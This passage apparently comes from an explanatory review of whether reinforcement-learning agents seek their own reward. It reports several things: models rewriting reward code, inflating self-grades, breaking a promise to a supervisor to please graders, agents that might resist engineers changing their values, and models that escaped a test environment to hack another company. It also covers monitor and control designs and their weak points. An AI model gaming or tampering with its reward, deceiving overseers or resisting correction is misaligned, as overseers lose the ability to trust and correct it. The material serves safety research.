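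This distinction bears on an argument between Turner and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the resulting positions. Gwern says it optimises reward, since more search corrects the network's errors and the program will give up pieces to make a win more certain. Turner says it plays extremely well without the search, so most of the optimisation comes from the learned judgments. But for AlphaZero, winning the game is the same as getting the reward, and its model covers only the board. It can't search for a way to get the reward without winning, so its play can't show whether it would choose one.

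Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, focuses on the training algorithm rather than the agent. If an agent can affect the computer it runs on, some possible policies tamper with the reward register and score higher than any honest policy. A powerful enough training algorithm should therefore tend to find them. The resulting agent might aim for a large number in a particular piece of memory, which is a fact about the world, like the location of a pizza, rather than for reward as such.

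A commenter replied that training can reinforce only what the agent actually does, so it cannot reinforce a tampering policy the agent never tries, even if that policy is the best one. Gao answered that this assumes a weak algorithm, and that a stronger one could choose its own experiments or steer the agent towards rewards the agent had not noticed.

The reply is right about ordinary policy-gradient training, but a very rare accident may be enough. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode, it will tamper about ten times in ten million episodes, unless it learns something that lowers the chance. Turner's foresighted robot has learned something like this, but a less far-sighted agent can avoid tampering only by luck.

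Gwern objects more broadly that Turner's claim covers few real agents, because model-free training can produce an agent that tracks reward. He imagines a network that chooses between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. With no memory, the network learns to choose left and keeps doing so after the experimenter swaps the levers, until more training changes its weights. If the network instead receives its history of rewards as an input, it switches to the right-hand lever after perhaps five failures, without any change to its weights.

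The example is also relevant to Millidge's puzzle, because the second network adjusts to a change in reward without retraining. It needs a few failures first, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. Gwern adds that a network with an input showing which lever gives reward could learn to switch without any failures. The example undermines the general rule that model-free training yields only fixed habits. It does not show that the network seeks the reward signal for its own sake, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task.

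### Planning by learned desires

Byrnes had already argued, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, that a planner can pursue something other than reward. His agent cannot look up its reward function and instead learns what to want from the rewards it has experienced. He pictures a planner with desires and a "demon" that edits them whenever the reward differs from what the planner expected. The planner acts on its current desires, which may or may not include a desire for the reward signal.

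Byrnes expects many such agents to have a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want more reward, all else equal. He thinks a strong drive, in which the agent wants nothing else, is less likely, because credit tends to go to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late to be a good candidate. Credit assignment may also be biased towards simple sights and tastes over abstract ideas.

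Millidge's most interesting reason why an agent would not seek its own reward signal is what he calls "finders keepers". Suppose a child has learned that candy brings a reward of 3, and later learns that candy works by triggering certain brain signals. Candy already predicts the full reward, so the prediction error is still 3 − 3 = 0, and the child has no error from which to learn a desire for the signals themselves.

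"Finders keepers" can stop the idea of the signal from becoming attractive, but it doesn't protect an agent that has already tried a new route to the signal. If eating candy now also triggers an electrode current worth 5, the error is 3 + 5 − 3 = 5, and the demon will credit something new.

Herd doubts that learned desires will keep very capable agents from seeking reward. He thinks people optimise for reward, but badly, because they judge a plan by the few consequences that stand out. Someone who refuses a machine that would provide endless pleasant experiences may be thinking mainly of the family they would leave behind. Herd expects more capable planners to pursue reward more accurately. His argument is theoretical and applies best to agents that score plans by predicted reward. Getting better at satisfying its desires would not by itself make Byrnes's planner desire reward instead.

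### Turner's revision and his test

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it were reinforced early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before RL begins, so RL could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner adds that models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward and may come to act it out.

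He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a credible published result showed a system that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
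- It learned this from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximise reward.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

The third condition excludes specification gaming, which Turner says accounts for nearly all the "reward hacking" seen in language models. The test is useful because it separates motives that produce the same behavior whenever doing the task also earns the reward. But it is so strict that it would not count a system that chose reward over the task 60% of the time, even though few people would want to rely on such a system.

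### Whether an agent would protect its values

Shard theory explains why an agent might never want its reward signal, while the hedonic loop explains why a pleasure becomes less attractive once the agent has it. An agent with both protections could still become addicted to an electrode it found by accident, because Turner's argument applies only before the agent first stimulates itself, and the loop doesn't regulate a signal added downstream of it.

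The two accounts conflict over outside control. Millidge's proposal depends on the agent leaving its loop alone. But Turner's robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and that also gives it a reason to stop others from changing what it cares about. In a remark Turner quotes, Pope concludes that the AI would probably want control of the button, to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Byrnes likewise expects his planner to sabotage the demon unless it has come to like and endorse the demon's work.

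The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the loop changes. Byrnes would not mind if his brain gradually shifted his taste from chocolate to strawberry ice cream, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. Hunger is closer to the ice cream case, because a person who is full expects to want dinner tomorrow and keeps the habit of eating when hungry. If an engineer permanently turned down one of an agent's main goals, that would be closer to making Byrnes stop loving his children. The fact that people easily accept hunger and fullness is therefore weak evidence that an agent would accept such a change.

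Millidge's simplest model-free agents might accept the engineer's intervention because they cannot foresee it. They also could not foresee what pressing the reward button would do to them. If they had foresight, they would have Turner's reason to leave the button alone, but also a reason to resist the engineer.

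## What the argument implies for AI systems trained with reinforcement learning

Millidge proposes that, for AI systems, an engineer take over the role of the hypothalamus. A general RL agent would pursue several objectives, and an outer "value program" would raise and lower their weights while the agent ran. The program could turn down an objective the agent was pursuing too hard, or let people correct a wrong reward. It could also cap how hard the agent optimises, and stop it from acting when its uncertainty about its reward is high.

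Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for making a program faster and for keeping its features intact. Once the program runs in under a second, the value program might cut the weight on speed from 1 to 0.1, so that a further speedup is no longer worth the risk of breaking something. It might also keep two separately learned estimates of the reward. If one scores a plan at 8 and the other at −5, an ordinary agent would go ahead because the average is 1.5, but the value program would stop and ask someone because the estimates disagree.

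Millidge leaves the choice of value program to experiment. He thinks the main problem is finding RL algorithms that respond to the weights at all.

### Levers in language models

Prompting is the most familiar way to steer a language model. It works immediately and needs no retraining, but it can be weak against behaviour learned through RL. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints a 2025 result from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The prompt explained that researchers would build on the model's work and asked it to take no shortcuts, but the model still exploited the scoring 70% of the time.

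Blending models trained on different rewards comes closer to what Millidge had in mind. RL for language models often includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. If *p(y)* is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, *r(y)* the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives *y* a probability proportional to

p(y) e^(r(y)/β)

This resembles linear RL, with the starting model in place of the passive dynamics. Now suppose engineers train one copy on a reward for detail, r₁, and another on a reward for brevity, r₂. They raise the first copy's probabilities to the power *w* and the second's to the power 1 − *w*, and multiply the two. The result is proportional to

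p(y) e^((w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y))/β)

which is the best policy for the weighted average of the two rewards. The engineers can change *w* for every request. In this example the starting model is equally likely to give any of three answers, β is 1, and the blend weights both copies equally:

| Answer | Reward for detail | Reward for brevity | Detail copy | Brevity copy | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
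| Long | 2 | 0 | 57% | 8% | 27% |
| Short | 0 | 2 | 8% | 57% | 27% |
| Medium | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 35% | 45% |

The medium answer ranks first in the blend but in neither copy. With *w* at 0.8, the long answer rises to 45% and the short one falls to 14%.

The calculation is exact only for whole answers. A language model writes about a word at a time, and blending at each word adds up values that the copies learned separately. This can fail as it did in the maze, where the sum included the value of both food and water but the agent could take only one.

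A more serious limit is that the weights can only trade one reward off against another. If an exploit scores 10 on both rewards, it also scores 10 on every weighted average of them. The value program would need another objective on which the exploit scores badly, and someone would have to think of that objective beforehand.

### Who controls the levers

Herd was less excited than Millidge about what this means for alignment. He wrote that being able to give an agent a new goal is useful while someone controls it, but he expects any AI at or above human level to eventually gain autonomy and then do whatever it wants. He also thinks humans are a poor model to copy because he sees them as barely aligned on average.

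Millidge replied that people are exceptionally well aligned to their basic drives, and that choosing not to follow them is rare and extremely hard. He thinks people are less reliable about morality and empathy because the hypothalamus has no built-in drives for these. He concludes that fairly simple loops can control a vastly more complex brain.

But honesty and helpfulness look more like morality than like hunger, so Millidge's own explanation implies that a designer would have to build the missing drives. Hunger also has an unusually good sensor, because the signal comes from the fat itself. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and when an animal has little fat, its low leptin makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus more active and the animal hungrier. Honesty has no such sensor, so a developer who wants to reward it has to rely on a grader that can be wrong.

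The analogy with animals is weakest on access to the reward system, because an AI agent that writes and runs code may be able to reach the files that score it, whereas a hungry animal cannot edit its hypothalamus. In a footnote to *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking*, Millidge (2025) writes that an agent with complete access to its own internals is strongly likely to wirehead by default. Neural networks seem to favour simple solutions, and "find the reward counter and raise it" is a short program that solves every task.

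This claim is much stronger than his 2023 footnote, which credited hedonic loops with partly preventing wireheading. But it still describes where training would end up if it explored enough, so it faces the earlier objection that training cannot reinforce a trick the agent never tries. How easily a model finds the trick is partly an empirical question.

### Models that set their own reward

Anthropic's "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024) was an early experiment on this. The researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery, and in rare cases the models went on to rewrite their own reward code. This was reward tampering in the full sense, although the researchers had designed the series to lead towards it.

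Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made the trick much easier to find. They first give a formal condition. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and some action that is always available makes the observed reward 1 whatever the agent has actually achieved. Suppose too that honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. An agent that always manipulates the signal collects

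1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step, and does the best it can afterwards, collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). That is at least 1 − r less than it would collect by wireheading from the start. If honest work earns 0.8, each honest step reduces the agent's total by at least 0.2, however much it cares about the future.

To test this, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, an external score set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

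When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. Across the experiment, the gap between grade and accuracy on summaries reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the inflation, and the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

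Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it fits the definition because the models raised the signal directly. The tampering was mild, since the experimenters had given the models control of the signal. It is also weak evidence about motive, because training would reinforce high self-grades even in a model with no concept of reward. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so inflating grades need not stop a model from answering correctly.

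The same thing happens with less obvious loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a built-in flaw, including one that allowed reward tampering and one that relied on self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the flaws during RL without being told to.

### A motive to please the grader

Researchers use "reward hacking" for both tampering and specification gaming. A coding model games the specification if it writes a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, and it tampers if it edits the test file. Either behaviour could be a narrow habit or come from a general aim of getting a high score.

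Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, designed a test for the general aim. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output. This is difficult to test because a model trying to score well and a model trying to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the job. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

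The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. They trained one copy on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model that followed the developer's preferences would have a negative gap.

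They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users and developers, or between either group and a fictional EU regulation. RL had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

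In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The gaps are more informative than the individual rates, because both sets of documents made the early version keep its promises more often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

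Like the salt-deprived rats, the late version changed its behaviour when the value of the outcome changed, although it had not practised the task under the new reward. The researchers had to retrain the model to change its beliefs, so this was not control at run time. Still, it suggests that RL can produce an agent whose aims are easy to redirect, as Millidge hoped, but that the agent may pursue what the grader rewards even when the developer wants something else. Such an agent also illustrates Herd's worry, since it has no reason to keep behaving well once it believes nobody is grading it.

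The model broke a promise but did not tamper with the scoring process, so the result also fails to meet Turner's test, which requires an attempt to influence the signal itself. The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### How general the motive is

Training a model to hack its rewards can strengthen its motive to seek reward. The mean grader gap of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 33 points to 86 after such training, though a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also hack without seeking reward, for example if it learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about reward. They add that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it expects good behaviour to score well.

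MIRI cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, which makes many of them look deliberate. But a model can deliberately cheat on one kind of test without caring about reward in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training a model that learned a wide range of hacks and "some light drive" to use them. The model sometimes found new hacks in new settings, but its behaviour changed little beyond seeking success where it was fairly easy to get.

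The o3 result may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and a result from Olmo 3 cannot refute one from o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any RL run will produce a reward-seeker.

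The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Training can reinforce each shortcut at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the limit for each shortcut falls to 10, while the limit for the habit stays at 1,000.

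*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can become dominant by the end if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Both papers are about how a motive spreads, and neither is evidence that models tamper.

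When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training cases in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly will score well on these cases too, and if variety does favour reward-seeking, adding them may strengthen the habit.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a remedy that is closer to a hedonic loop. If a model has a preference that is easy to satisfy, such as for a high score, developers could satisfy it as long as they do not catch the model behaving dangerously. The model would then have less to gain from disempowering them, and its better motives would have more influence on its behavior.

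Giving a model reward to discourage it from seizing the supply could work only if its desire for reward has a limit. A full rat loses interest in sugar water but not in electrical stimulation of its brain. If a model's desire for reward is like hunger, a modest amount could satisfy it, but if it is like the rat's desire for stimulation, the model would still gain by seizing the supply.

### Millidge's later views

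By February 2025, Millidge was applying the idea of a feedback loop to the whole process of alignment. He objected to the assumption that people must give an AI system exactly the right values at the start if it will keep learning after release or improve itself. He compared this to trying to reach Mars by aiming a rocket precisely and then switching off the engines. The rocket would miss because small errors would grow into enormous ones, so real spacecraft measure and correct their course along the way.

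A controller for an AI system would need sensors, such as behavioural tests and methods for reading a network's internal states. It would also need actuators, or dependable ways to push the system back towards a target, such as further training or direct changes to its internal activity. Someone would have to define that target, at least well enough to measure how far the system was from it.

The delay between measuring an error and correcting it would have to be short. Suppose the system is 4 units off course and the controller subtracts the whole measured error in each round. If the readings are up to date, the error is gone after one round, but if they are one round old, the error runs 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4 and keeps oscillating. Millidge proposes pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement until the tests are finished.

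Millidge kept the claim that a simple controller can manage something much more complex, again using hunger and thirst as examples. But he no longer required that goals change without retraining, since retraining is now one of the actuators. This makes the proposal easier to carry out with existing methods, because it no longer depends on finding the algorithm he was looking for in the 2023 post. The sensors become the weak point, because if a model behaves well only when its input looks like a graded test, behavioural tests will wrongly indicate that it needs no correction.

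His April 2025 post on reward hacking is more pessimistic about RL itself. In 2023 he had thought that RL might turn out to be relatively controllable. In the 2025 post he admitted that he had worried too little about reward hacking because he had been thinking of Atari games, where an agent might stumble on a bizarre sequence of moves that crashes the score counter. Such hacks are complicated and work in only one game, so larger models with more varied training should be less prone to them. In coding, however, editing the tests is simple and works in almost any task. If a hack is simpler than the intended solution and earns more reward, an agent trained for long enough will find it.

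Millidge's proposed remedy was to train a detector against a model that is itself trained to cheat without being noticed. The cheating model would get problems that nobody could solve honestly, for instance because crucial information was missing. The detector could learn from the cheating model's internal activity, while the cheating model would learn only from whether its cheating went undetected. Developers would then use the detector on the model they meant to release. Millidge had not tested the idea, and he warned that it involves deliberately building the most deceptive model possible.

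He returned to the subject in August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By his account, the models' task was impossible because the files they needed were missing, so they looked for the answers elsewhere. This was specification gaming as defined here, because the models did not tamper with the scoring, but it was more harmful than anything in the tampering experiments.

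Several of his new proposals address that situation. A model should be able to appeal against an impossible task or a faulty grader, with evidence that a separate judge can check. To discourage frivolous appeals, he would have the model state its probability of winning and penalize it by the squared error. If its real chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.65 for saying 90%. After each task, the model would also have to confess any cheating, and it would earn a separate reward for an accurate confession. Random audits would check for cheating that the grader missed and the model did not confess.

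Millidge has become less hopeful about one part of the value program. In 2023 he wanted agents to hold back when they were unsure of their reward. He still thinks this is right in principle, but he now calls the fully Bayesian version, in which the agent keeps a probability for every possible reward function, a disappointment in practice. It takes a lot of computation, and people lack the information to specify the uncertainty, just as they do for the reward.

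Some control at run time is still possible in another form. Millidge suggests using RL only to generate examples of behaviour, labelling each with its reward and whether it involved cheating, and then training a fresh model to imitate whatever kind of example a user asks for. At run time, an operator could ask for a good score instead of the highest possible one, and for no cheating. Because the model would be trained to imitate, it would have no training incentive to raise its reward. But if undetected cheating were labelled as honest, the model would learn to cheat in the same way when someone asked for honest work. Millidge also concedes that none of these measures would stop a model that broke into the system running them.
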